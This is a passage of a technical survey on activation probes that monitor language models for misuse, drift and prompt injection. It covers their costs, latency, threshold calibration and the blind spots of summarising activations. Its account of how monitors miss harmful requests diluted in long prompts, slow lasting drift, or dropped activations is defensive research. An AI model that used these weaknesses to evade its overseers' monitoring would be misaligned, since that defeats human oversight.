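Deleting the text and keeping the activations doesn't protect users' privacy. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states in standard transformers, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input from those states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states. Its tests included medical dialogues. Adding noise as a defense didn't stop the attacks from recovering text with a similar meaning, even when the noise badly damaged the model's output. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concludes that the last-layer states of GPT-2 are as sensitive as the original text.

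Stored activations should have the same access limits and deletion dates as the conversation. Storing only a random projection of them is probably not enough protection, because someone with the model and the projection matrix could run candidate texts through the model and compare the results. A single score per token reveals much less, although a score for emotional distress would still be sensitive.

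### Disk and loading costs in training

Training a monitor usually requires activations from many texts. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compressed its activations for thousands of images from dozens of layers in six models, because storing them in full would have taken too much space. According to the paper, this compression limits the conclusions that can be drawn.

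*CLT-Forge* supports both computing activations as needed and storing them once for reuse. Storing them typically takes several terabytes, but it is much more efficient when training goes through the same data many times.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how many different activations a sparse autoencoder needs for training. Activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take 8 KiB per token, so training on 1.28 billion tokens without reusing any activations would require 9.54 TiB. With only 20 million activations (152.6 GiB), each used 64 times, an autoencoder with about 16,000 features reproduced a share of the variance within 0.005 of the best result. An autoencoder with about 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, which reduced the saving to eightfold. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact thresholds are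 uncertain.

The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in storage. If producing an activation takes four times as much computation as one training step on it, reusing each activation 64 times reduces the total computation only by a factor of 4.7, because the number of training steps stays the same. The method also doesn't help with storing a monitored conversation. Training examples are largely interchangeable, but a monitor for drift or loops needs the conversation's own steps in order.

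Bakker and Louizos found that once the activations were on disk, loading them into working memory was the slowest part of calculating the angles. One vector for each of 1,000 examples takes about 500 MB. Storing a vector for every token of 800-token replies would have taken about 420 GB. Disk space was cheap in the high-stakes study, but training its probes took a machine with about 200 GB of working memory. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activations from texts of up to a million tokens didn't fit into the memory of even large accelerator clusters, which helped make training 22 times as expensive as on short texts.

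### When a monitor pays for itself

A monitor can make up for the resources it uses if it saves computation elsewhere. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop AI agents that were likely to fail. The agents played a text-based crafting game or shopped in a simulated online store. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe read one activation from the end of the agent's latest action, and the software stopped the attempt if the predicted risk of failure was too high.

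An attempt that would eventually succeed has to pass all six checks. If each check passes 98 percent of such attempts, the share that passes all six depends on whether the checks reject the same ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of successes overall. When they aimed to keep 90 percent, they saved between 24.7 and 60.2 percent of generated tokens, depending on the agent and task. For the agent and task with the largest saving, aiming to keep 95 percent reduced it from 60.2 to 45.0 percent.

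They recovered the activations for these tests by replaying logged attempts. The number of monitored attempts needed to pay back the initial cost is

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\,C - C_{\text{mon}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{data}}$ is the compute used once to collect attempts, extract activations and train the probes. $C$ is the average compute used by an attempt without monitoring, $s$ is the fraction saved, and $C_{\text{mon}}$ is the compute used to monitor one attempt. All amounts of compute are in the same unit, such as the compute needed to generate one token.

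Suppose that an attempt takes 5,000 tokens and that the developers collect 800 attempts, the number in each of the main tests. Generating them costs 4 million tokens, and replaying them at four times the speed adds the equivalent of 1 million. With a saving of 60.2 percent and a monitoring cost of 10 tokens per attempt,

$$N = \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{0.602 \times 5{,}000 - 10} \approx 1{,}670$$

If the developers already have the logs, the monitor's savings only need to offset the replay, which takes about 330 attempts. At the lowest saving, 24.7 percent, it takes about 4,100. In a harder household task, the weaker of two agents saved only 2.4 percent at the 95 percent target, which would raise the number to about 45,000.

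The formula leaves out the value of attempts that would have succeeded but that the monitor stops by mistake. If half of all attempts would succeed and the monitor stops a tenth of those, it loses one success in every 20 attempts. If replacing each lost success takes 10,000 tokens, that adds 500 tokens per attempt and raises the break-even point from about 1,670 to 2,000.

Proving that a monitor keeps enough successes also requires data. Ruan and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a 99 percent target with 95 percent confidence takes at least 299 separate successful attempts, even if the monitor stops none of them. If half of all attempts succeed, that means about 600 extra attempts, or 3 million tokens.

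The 10 tokens for monitoring are a guess, because Ruan and colleagues didn't measure this overhead. They point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can extract the necessary states during generation but writes them to shared storage, which takes time. In this example, monitoring would never produce a net saving if its overhead were equivalent to more than 3,010 tokens per attempt.

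## Measurements of compute, delay and false alarms on running systems

Ruan and colleagues replayed old attempts, so they couldn't measure how much a probe slows down a live model. Other groups have measured this while models were generating text, in one case for 64 users at once. Their measurements show that the added compute and delay are low enough for continuous monitoring. These monitors read activations throughout a conversation to detect harmful content, such as help with a cyberattack. A drift monitor would read the same activations and do similar arithmetic, so it should add similar compute and delay. Nobody has tested whether the existing monitors detect drift, loops or oscillation, so their detection rates don't apply to those problems.

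### Why a probe is cheap

A model already computes its activations to produce the next token, so a linear probe only has to multiply them by a set of weights and add the results. For an activation with $d$ entries, this takes about $2d$ operations per token. Reading all $L$ layers takes about $2Ld$. A second language model that reads the same text needs about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is its number of parameters.

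*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers of width 4,096. A probe on all the layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Combining the scores of many tokens adds very little. These are the approximate costs for one layer:

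| Monitor | Operations per token | What it keeps between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token only | $2d$, once | Nothing |
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | $2d$ | A sum and a count |
| Linear probe, rolling mean over $K$ tokens | $2d$ | The last $K$ scores |
| Attention probe with $H$ fixed queries | $4Hd$ | $2H$ numbers |
| Second language model | $2N$ | Its own key-value cache |

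Scoring the mean activation takes little compute because its score equals the average of the individual activations' scores. The monitor can therefore add up single numbers instead of whole vectors. This equality holds only for linear probes.

An attention probe computes a weighted average in which some tokens count for more than others. With a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$, both learned in training, its output at token $t$ is

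$$u_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q \cdot h_i}\,(v \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q \cdot h_i}}$$

Since the query $q$ never changes, each new token adds one term to the sum in the numerator and one to the sum in the denominator, and the monitor can then discard the activation. In ordinary attention, each token has its own query, which has to be compared with all the earlier tokens, so the computation per token keeps growing.

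All of this assumes that the operator is already running the model that the probe reads. A probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's. To monitor a model available only through an API, an operator would have to run the text through a second model and probe that one, at $2N$ operations per token. This would remove most of the probe's advantage over a text classifier.

The computation a probe saves matters because the probe has no information beyond what is in the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so an ideal monitor could learn at least as much from the text alone. Real text monitors are far from ideal, and good ones are large. According to Anthropic, linear probes add almost no computation and perform about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the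 main model.

### Smoothing and escalation at Anthropic

Single-token scores are too jumpy to act on. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a rolling mean over 16 tokens. For live use they replaced it with an exponential moving average,

$$\bar z_t = (1-a)\,\bar z_{t-1} + a\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the new score and $a$ is a small constant. This needs only one stored number instead of the last 16.

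Suppose the score is normally −4, the threshold is 0, and one stray token scores 10. The 16-token mean rises only to about −3.1, so there is no alarm. If the score instead jumps to 4 and stays there, the mean takes eight tokens to reach the threshold, so smoothing delays the alarm.

Unlike CUSUM, smoothing doesn't accumulate evidence. If drift moved the score permanently from −4 to −3, the smoothed mean would settle at −3 and never reach the threshold. A CUSUM with a reference value of −3.5 would gain half a point per token and raise an alarm fairly soon. A system built to catch openly harmful text could therefore miss a small, lasting shift in the score it tracks.

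The probe is the first stage of a two-stage system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on production traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal.

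In 100,000 exchanges, that means about 5,500 escalations and 50 refusals. The low flag rate belongs to the two stages together, and a probe acting alone at the same threshold would have stopped over a hundred times as many exchanges. (Nor is 0.05 percent a false-positive rate, since some of the flagged exchanges may really have been harmful.)

The final system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design in which a separate classifier read everything. A more efficient classifier cut compute by a factor of three, and calling it rarely accounted for most of the remaining reduction. Two designs in the same paper that used more compute refused slightly less production traffic than the final system, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent.

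OpenAI also uses probes as a first filter when monitoring its internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

### A probe with a memory

The most detailed measurements come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. The probe is designed to detect harmful requests and harmful help from the model.

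At each token, the probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers and reduces them to 64 features. A small recurrent network called a minGRU then updates a state $s$ of 128 numbers:

$$s_t = (1-g_t)\odot s_{t-1} + g_t \odot c_t$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the gate $g_t$ and the new content $c_t$ from the current features. Each entry of the gate sets how much of the old state the new content replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. Each entry of the state therefore works like an exponential moving average whose speed depends on the token. A final linear layer converts the state into a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and its state takes 512 bytes at four bytes per number, however long the conversation gets.

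Alfano and colleagues trained it on 52,387 conversations, mostly by AI agents using tools. A language-model judge had divided them into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labeled about a million of these as harmful or harmless. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a validation set would trigger it. These are the results on new conversations:

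| Monitor | Memory of earlier tokens | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 128 numbers | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.69 million |
| Mamba-2, another recurrent design | Fixed size | 93.3% | 12.1% | 0.76 million |
| Fixed-query attention | Two running sums | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.66 million |
| Ordinary attention | Features of every token | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.82 million, plus 1,024 per token so far |
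| Small neural network (MLP) | None | 83.3% | 8.7% | 1.31 million |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | The conversation itself | 72.7% | 7.2% | 208 billion |

The recurrent memory accounts for 5 percent of the Iris probe's arithmetic, and reducing 5,120 numbers to 64 takes nearly all the rest. The memoryless probe needs more arithmetic because it uses 128 features, a number the researchers selected by search. Ordinary attention, which keeps the features of every token, would need about 75 times as many operations as the Iris probe on a 100,000-token conversation.

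The fixed-query design resembles one that Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues, the OpenAI version adds a decay, presumably so that older tokens count for less, and learns from labels on whole turns. The result in the table therefore isn't a test of OpenAI's probe.

Part of the Iris probe's ten-point lead over the memoryless probe comes from raising more alarms. A fairer measure is an AUC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10 percent, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0.5. On this measure, the Iris probe scored 0.884 and the memoryless probe 0.835, so the memory does help find harmful chunks.

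Memory hardly helps a probe find harmful conversations. The Iris probe flagged 94.1 percent of them and the memoryless probe 92.7 percent, with almost the same share of false alarms. Harmful conversations in the test set contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and a monitor has to catch only one. The memoryless probe also has access to some earlier information, because Beam's attention has already copied it from earlier tokens into the current activation.

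The comparison may also overstate the advantage of the recurrent design, because some of the benefit of its memory might come from plain averaging. Alfano and colleagues tried smoothing the memoryless probe's scores over four tokens, which did not improve it enough for them to choose it, but they did not try a longer window like the 16 tokens Anthropic used.

The text classifiers had no special training for this task and made one judgment per chunk. All three that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than the Iris probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. A specialized probe can be more accurate than a language model on the long conversations it was built for, but probes are not generally more accurate.

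### What the memory needs from training

With 10,000 labeled chunks, the recurrent and memoryless probes performed about equally well. The recurrent probe performed better only with more data, and both were still improving at a million chunks.

Training also required labels that marked where the harm occurred. Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk. Its restricted AUC for recognizing harmful conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958, but its score for picking out harmful requests within them fell from 0.900 to 0.641. A recurrent drift monitor would probably need similar labels marking when the drift began, and the experiments on the Assistant Axis did not produce labels on that scale.

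Even with such labels, the alarms were often late. The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56 percent of the 2,828 harmful conversations. It came later in 28 percent and earlier in 10 percent, and the remaining 6 percent had no alarm. An earlier alarm could be a good prediction or a false alarm that happened to come first.

False alarms clustered in the harmful conversations, where the probe flagged 21 percent of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8 percent in conversations that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. A memory that fades slowly could also produce this pattern by keeping the score high after the harmful part has ended. Counting how many tokens the score takes to fall after a refusal would help to separate these explanations.

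### Long sessions

A fixed-size state loses some information as a conversation grows. In the synthetic part of the test set, every monitor, including the text classifiers, became less accurate as the number of preceding tokens increased, but the Iris probe was the most accurate at every length. Only 29 conversations reached 128,000 preceding tokens, so the result for the longest ones is imprecise. The later chunks also differ in content, which may explain part of the decline.

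Long sessions also create more chances for a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues ran the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, up to 1.02 million tokens long. The Iris probe flagged 18 sessions, or 0.56 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for the memoryless probe and 1.62 percent for fixed-query attention. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the Iris probe flagged fewer than either, though the differences are uncertain. Its state evidently doesn't become unstable well beyond the length of the longest training conversation, which had about 221,000 tokens. Because all these sessions were harmless, the test couldn't measure whether the probe still detects harm at those lengths.

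### Little arithmetic, noticeable delay

The Iris probe adds only 0.0015 percent to the roughly 46 billion operations Beam needs per token, but the slowdown in use was far larger.

Alfano and colleagues built the probe into SGLang, a program that serves language models to many users, and ran Beam on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Users received each token only after its score had arrived, so that the system could stop harmful text before anyone saw it. The probe either shared one of the four GPUs or had a fifth to itself. With 64 users at once, the results were:

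| | No probe | Shared GPU | Extra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total output | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase of about a third.

The drop in output on the shared GPU was over 3,000 times what would be expected from the arithmetic alone. Operation counts leave out the time it takes to move activations, schedule the probe's work and wait for its score. Even a very small calculation delays a token if the system has to finish the calculation before releasing the token.

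Total output also doesn't reflect the full delay. With the extra GPU, the system produced almost as many tokens as before, but a typical response took 11 percent longer. With the shared GPU, it took 18 percent longer. A busy server can work on other users' tokens while one user waits for a score, so the delay barely reduces total output.

Running the probe on an extra GPU to avoid the slowdown cut output per GPU by about 20 percent, because five GPUs did slightly less work than four had done without the probe. Sharing a GPU makes better use of the hardware unless response time matters more than cost, or unless one extra GPU can score the output of several copies of the model, which was not tested. Each figure is an average of two 20-minute runs, and a small part of the 4.8 percent comes from how the benchmark counted the time at the end of a run.

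A monitor for drift could avoid most of this delay. When a shift in character develops over several turns, a score that arrives a second late does little harm, so the software doesn't need to hold back each token.

### When a probe falls behind

*Undercurrent* supports both inline and asynchronous probes. An operator specifies the layers and token positions to read, and the probe to use, in a short configuration file. The library attaches hooks, functions that run whenever the model finishes a chosen layer, and passes copies of the activations to the probe. An inline probe pauses the model while it works and can stop the response, whereas an asynchronous probe works from a queue while the model keeps running.

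A probe attached to a serving program can read the wrong data. vLLM processes tokens from many conversations together in one large table, and the rows change at every step as conversations start and finish. *Undercurrent* recomputes which row belongs to which conversation at each step, because a monitor could otherwise mix two users' trajectories. For some models, vLLM also returns the residual stream in two parts. A simple hook would capture only the latest MLP update, and the probe would still produce scores from this wrong input.

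In vLLM, an alarm from an inline probe can't stop the response immediately, and at least one more token usually gets through. If the operator sets a time limit on the probe's answer, the wait also holds up every other conversation in the same batch. If the probe doesn't answer in time, the operator can have the library continue the response, which risks missing a problem, or stop it, which can cause false alarms when the probe is merely slow.

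When a slow probe's queue is full, the library can discard the oldest waiting activation, discard the newest, or make the model wait, depending on the operator's choice. *Undercurrent* tested all three with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, and a queue with room for four:

| When the queue is full | Median time to last token | Activations processed | Activations lost |
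|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2.96 s | – | – |
| Discard the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| Discard the newest | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| Make the model wait | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

The two rules that discard activations didn't slow the model down, and the slightly shorter times are probably noise. But the probe lost half of the trajectory. This would roughly double CUSUM's delay in tokens, because evidence would arrive half as fast. A cycle detector would also need each activation's token position to count steps correctly. The library counts the discarded activations, and any drift monitor should report that count with its result, since a monitor that raises no alarm may have missed most of the conversation.

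The timings are weak evidence about large models because they come from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, running on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7 percent of the 47 milliseconds per token. If a GPU produced a token every 10 milliseconds and the probes still took 1.28 milliseconds, they would add 13 percent.

### How thresholds fail in use

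An operator usually starts from a false-alarm budget, the share of normal cases on which the monitor may raise an alarm. If each reading of a normal conversation has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ readings is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent after ten readings and 64 percent after twenty. Correlation between readings makes the real figure lower, by an amount the formula doesn't give. The safest approach is to set the threshold on whole conversations, as Alfano and colleagues did.

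Setting a threshold this way requires more normal conversations when the false-alarm budget is smaller. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among $m$ normal conversations as the threshold. This threshold will be too low for a budget $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores fall below the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability at or below 5 percent, a budget of 10 percent requires 29 normal conversations, 5 percent requires 59, and 0.1 percent requires nearly 3,000.

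One of Gao's tests, on an agent that performs tasks on websites, had only 23 independent normal cases. That was too few for any threshold to meet even the 10 percent false-alarm budget with the required confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao counts this as a failure to find a threshold, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A threshold can also fail even when the calibration set is large enough. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, both when setting the thresholds and when testing them. The thresholds were meant to allow a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but the rate was 18.7 percent for the main activation monitor and 20 percent for one that combined activations with other observable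 data. The thresholds already allowed for repeated readings, so these can't explain the excess, and the test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases.

A high AUC did not rule this out. Another probe in the same test had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold that allows 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. When few false alarms are allowed, the threshold depends on the few normal cases with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUC. Gao calls the test inconclusive because it fell short of the 40 positive cases required in advance, though the result is still discouraging.

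The Iris probe shows the same problem on a larger scale. With its threshold fixed at the 5 percent setting, it flagged these shares of harmless conversations:

| Source | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions with real users | 0.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a data vendor | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of almost 9 points, but the overall spread is much too wide to be chance. The main test set, which contained all of these sources except the coding sessions, averaged 5.4 percent. The threshold seemed to have carried over well because the sources above and below the budget roughly canceled out.

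An operator could set a separate threshold for each type of use, but this requires enough normal conversations of every type. The operator could instead keep adjusting the threshold so that recent traffic always produces the intended number of alarms. For a drift monitor, this would have the same weakness as a moving baseline, because the alarm rate would stay at its target while the model drifted.

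## Comparison tests of what summaries leave out

Adjusting a threshold doesn't help if the monitor has already removed the change it is supposed to detect. Suppose that a reading alternates between +1 and −1 from one token to the next. Its average is zero, the same as for a reading that never moves. A monitor that samples every second token gets +1 each time, so the reading looks constant. Here are three readings over eight tokens:

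| Reading | Mean | Maximum | Every second token | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 2 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0.29 |

The alternation and the single switch contain the same eight numbers in a different order. Any summary that ignores order, such as the mean, maximum or variance, is therefore the same for the oscillation as for the lasting shift.

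Information theory has a general rule about this, called the data-processing inequality. In words, no later analysis can recover what a summary discarded. If $H$ is the full history, $S$ a summary that the monitor computes from $H$ alone, and $Q$ the question (such as whether the model drifted), then

$$I(Q;S) \le I(Q;H)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other.

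The rule doesn't give the size of the loss, which can range from none to total depending on the question. For example, the one number that CUSUM stores is enough for an optimal alarm when the observations are independent and the designer knows both distributions, but it can't reveal a cycle. An operator who has saved the text can also recover the history by replaying the text. The rule assumes an ideal analysis, whereas a real probe with limited training data may do better on a good summary than on the full history, so only experiments can show how much a summary loses in practice.

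### A short request in a very long prompt

The clearest measurement is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers trained most of them on 3,175 examples, none of them long. For the main test, they inserted harmful requests into long prompts full of code from public repositories, at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

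| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Weighted mean over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, smoothed | Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | Maximum over weighted means of 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
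| Attention, trained on long inputs | Weighted mean over all tokens | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The percentages in the first five rows are consistent with a set of 231 attacks, of which the linear probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7. The better probes missed so few attacks that their ranking is uncertain, but they clearly outperformed the linear and attention probes.

The mean fails on long prompts because ordinary tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10, all other tokens score −2 on average, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −1.9993. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. If the ordinary scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 900,000 of them still varies by about 0.002 from prompt to prompt, about three times what the request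 adds.

An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but how much they need depends on the length of the prompt. In the 100-token prompt, they get half of the total weight even if every token counts equally. To get half in the long prompt, each would need about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Short training prompts don't require such a ratio. After training on long inputs, the same kind of probe missed only 1.34 percent of attacks (apparently on a slightly different set), so much of the original loss came from the training rather than the weighted mean itself.

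The thresholds probably contributed too. The researchers set them without long prompts, and the attention probe raised no false alarms on 812 harmless long prompts. A lower threshold for long inputs might therefore have caught more attacks. The study gives no AUC for these inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the information was actually lost.

Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower it. But every extra token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59 percent for one of 900,000. The probe with 20 maxima caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts, so its alarms were of little use. A version with fewer maxima flagged 7.76 percent. Probes of this type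 also varied widely from one training run to the next, so 82 percent is more of a worst case than a typical result.

The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time, so one stray token is less likely to cause an alarm. It then takes the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a short request. The researchers chose this probe after comparing the candidates on the test sets, which may make its results look slightly better than they should. Its miss rate also depends on the threshold. When they chose a threshold that gave less weight to misses, the probe missed 9.96 percent of the long attacks and flagged 0.37 percent of the harmless prompts.

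Training on long inputs is the direct remedy, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Across all nine test sets, the attention probe's weighted error was 3.53 percent with short training and 2.38 percent with long training, while the selected probe's was 2.64 percent. The selected probe's better way of combining tokens therefore achieved most of the reduction in error at a small fraction of the cost.

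A ten-token window suits a request that sits in one place, but evidence of drift can be spread over many turns. The study has one test that resembles drift, using conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and gradually become malicious. The selected probe missed 26 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for the attention probe and 63 percent for the mean. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text itself, missed 14 percent. Access to the full text doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 percent of the long attacks.

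In other settings, the choice between mean and maximum hardly matters. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two for detecting hallucinations in LongFact++, a collection of long factual answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.783 for the maximum and 0.759 for the mean. With Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.739 for both. A smooth compromise between the two did slightly better than either. These answers are far shorter than the Gemini prompts, and errors may take up more of the text, so averaging dilutes the signal less.

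Averaging can also introduce errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes probes that judge whether a claim is true from the difference between two averaged sets of activations. The difference came almost entirely from the last token, so averaging just divided it by the length of the text. Without this division, the share of claims that one probe classified as true fell from 66 to 55 percent on one dataset, which shows that the length of a claim had been affecting the verdict.

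### What lies outside the chosen directions

A projection discards dimensions instead of time steps. Lu and colleagues found that all the persona directions together covered only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in ordinary chat replies, depending on the model, and the Assistant Axis alone must cover less. A monitor that keeps only the projections onto these directions therefore loses about two-thirds of the variance or more.

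The loss may be harmless. Lu and colleagues think the remaining variation is probably related to the content and syntax of the reply. A monitor for changes of character shouldn't react when the topic changes, and removing that variation makes its score steadier. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, since grammar can change the activation a lot without being relevant to safety.

A direction that hardly varies in ordinary chats can still be the one that matters in a failure, and if nobody anticipated that failure, the summary won't include its direction. In a model with a width of 8,192, a change in a random direction shows up on any single axis at about 1 percent of its true length, and 19 directions together capture only about 5 percent of that length. Real changes aren't random, so a well-chosen set should do better. But the angel and demon roles lie about equally far along the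 Assistant Axis, even though they differ in the way a safety monitor is meant to detect.

As a precaution, a monitor can also store the length of what remains of the state after subtracting the known directions, which adds only one more number. This length would rise when the state moved somewhere unfamiliar, but it wouldn't show why. Many harmless changes of subject would also raise it, so it is better suited to triggering a replay of the text than to raising an alarm.

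Lu and colleagues also average over all the tokens of a reply, which causes dilution on a smaller scale. A departure that lasts ten tokens in a 500-token reply makes up only 2 percent of the tokens averaged.

### Sparse autoencoders and time

A sparse autoencoder keeps more of the activation and doesn't need a list of directions in advance, but it still omits some of the activation. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several types with 16,384 features, of which about 20 were active at each token. A standard type accounted for 94 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M, a small model, but only 73 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The remaining 27 percent could be noise or could contain the failure, and someone who monitors only the features can't tell which.

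Standard autoencoders also treat each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that their training objective amounts to assuming that features are independent from one token to the next and that every token needs about the same number of them. The second assumption fails if topics and instructions accumulate as a text gets longer, because the fixed number of active features then becomes too small.

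Luo and colleagues tested the first assumption and found it wrong too. After a feature switched on, the activation kept pointing partly along that feature's direction. In their fitted curves, this effect fell to about a quarter of its initial size between one and 64 tokens later. In text assembled from unrelated sentences, it fell to 2 or 3 percent.

Their solution is to give each feature its own memory. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, its stored state is

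$$s_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, s_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

This is an exponential moving average, but training sets a separate $\lambda_j$ for each feature. A value near 0 makes the feature follow the current token, and a value near 1 makes it change slowly. The new autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as the standard one, explaining 93 percent of the variance in Pythia and 73 percent in Gemma. Most features were fast, often responding to a particular word or piece of code, while the slow ones tended to follow broad subjects such as cosmology.

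Luo and colleagues then tested whether the slow features could help a monitor detect a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, after the agent had read past it. They ran agent records through Gemma-2-2B, including only failed attacks so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing a harmful action. They trained linear probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them without retraining up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard autoencoders gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. The slowest 1 percent of features kept a clearer signal.

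The stored state can't explain much of this on its own. The slowest-decaying example feature that the paper lists for Gemma has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, so its state halves every eight tokens and has practically vanished after 350. Keeping a tenth of the state that long would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.993. The same features probably kept switching on again because Gemma's attention still had access to the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms contribute. The other probes may have lost accuracy because the information changed form rather than disappeared, in which case a probe trained on later tokens could have found it.

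Other designs have a preset place for slow information. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a fixed group of features for it and trains them to stay similar at neighboring tokens. *Priors in Time* divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part, which could help detect sudden changes. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, this design accounted for only 62 percent of the variance in Gemma, despite having about a billion extra parameters. But they trained it on the same 500 million tokens as the much smaller autoencoders, which may have been too few.

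Smoothing a standard autoencoder's features after training would be simpler, but it may not work as well. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that ordinary features flicker between video frames. Training the features to be steady also made them more informative to a probe, while smoothing them afterwards only made them steadier. If features also flicker on text, a monitor that counts how often they switch on and off could wrongly report oscillation.

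All these methods favor information that changes slowly, so they can hide fast oscillation. When a swing reverses at every token, a feature's state keeps only 5 percent of it with a $\lambda$ of 0.9, but 77 percent with a $\lambda$ of 0.13, which is about the median in Pythia. A monitor should therefore read the slow, high-$\lambda$ features to detect drift and the fast, low-$\lambda$ ones to detect rapid alternation.

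### Keeping both the layer and the step

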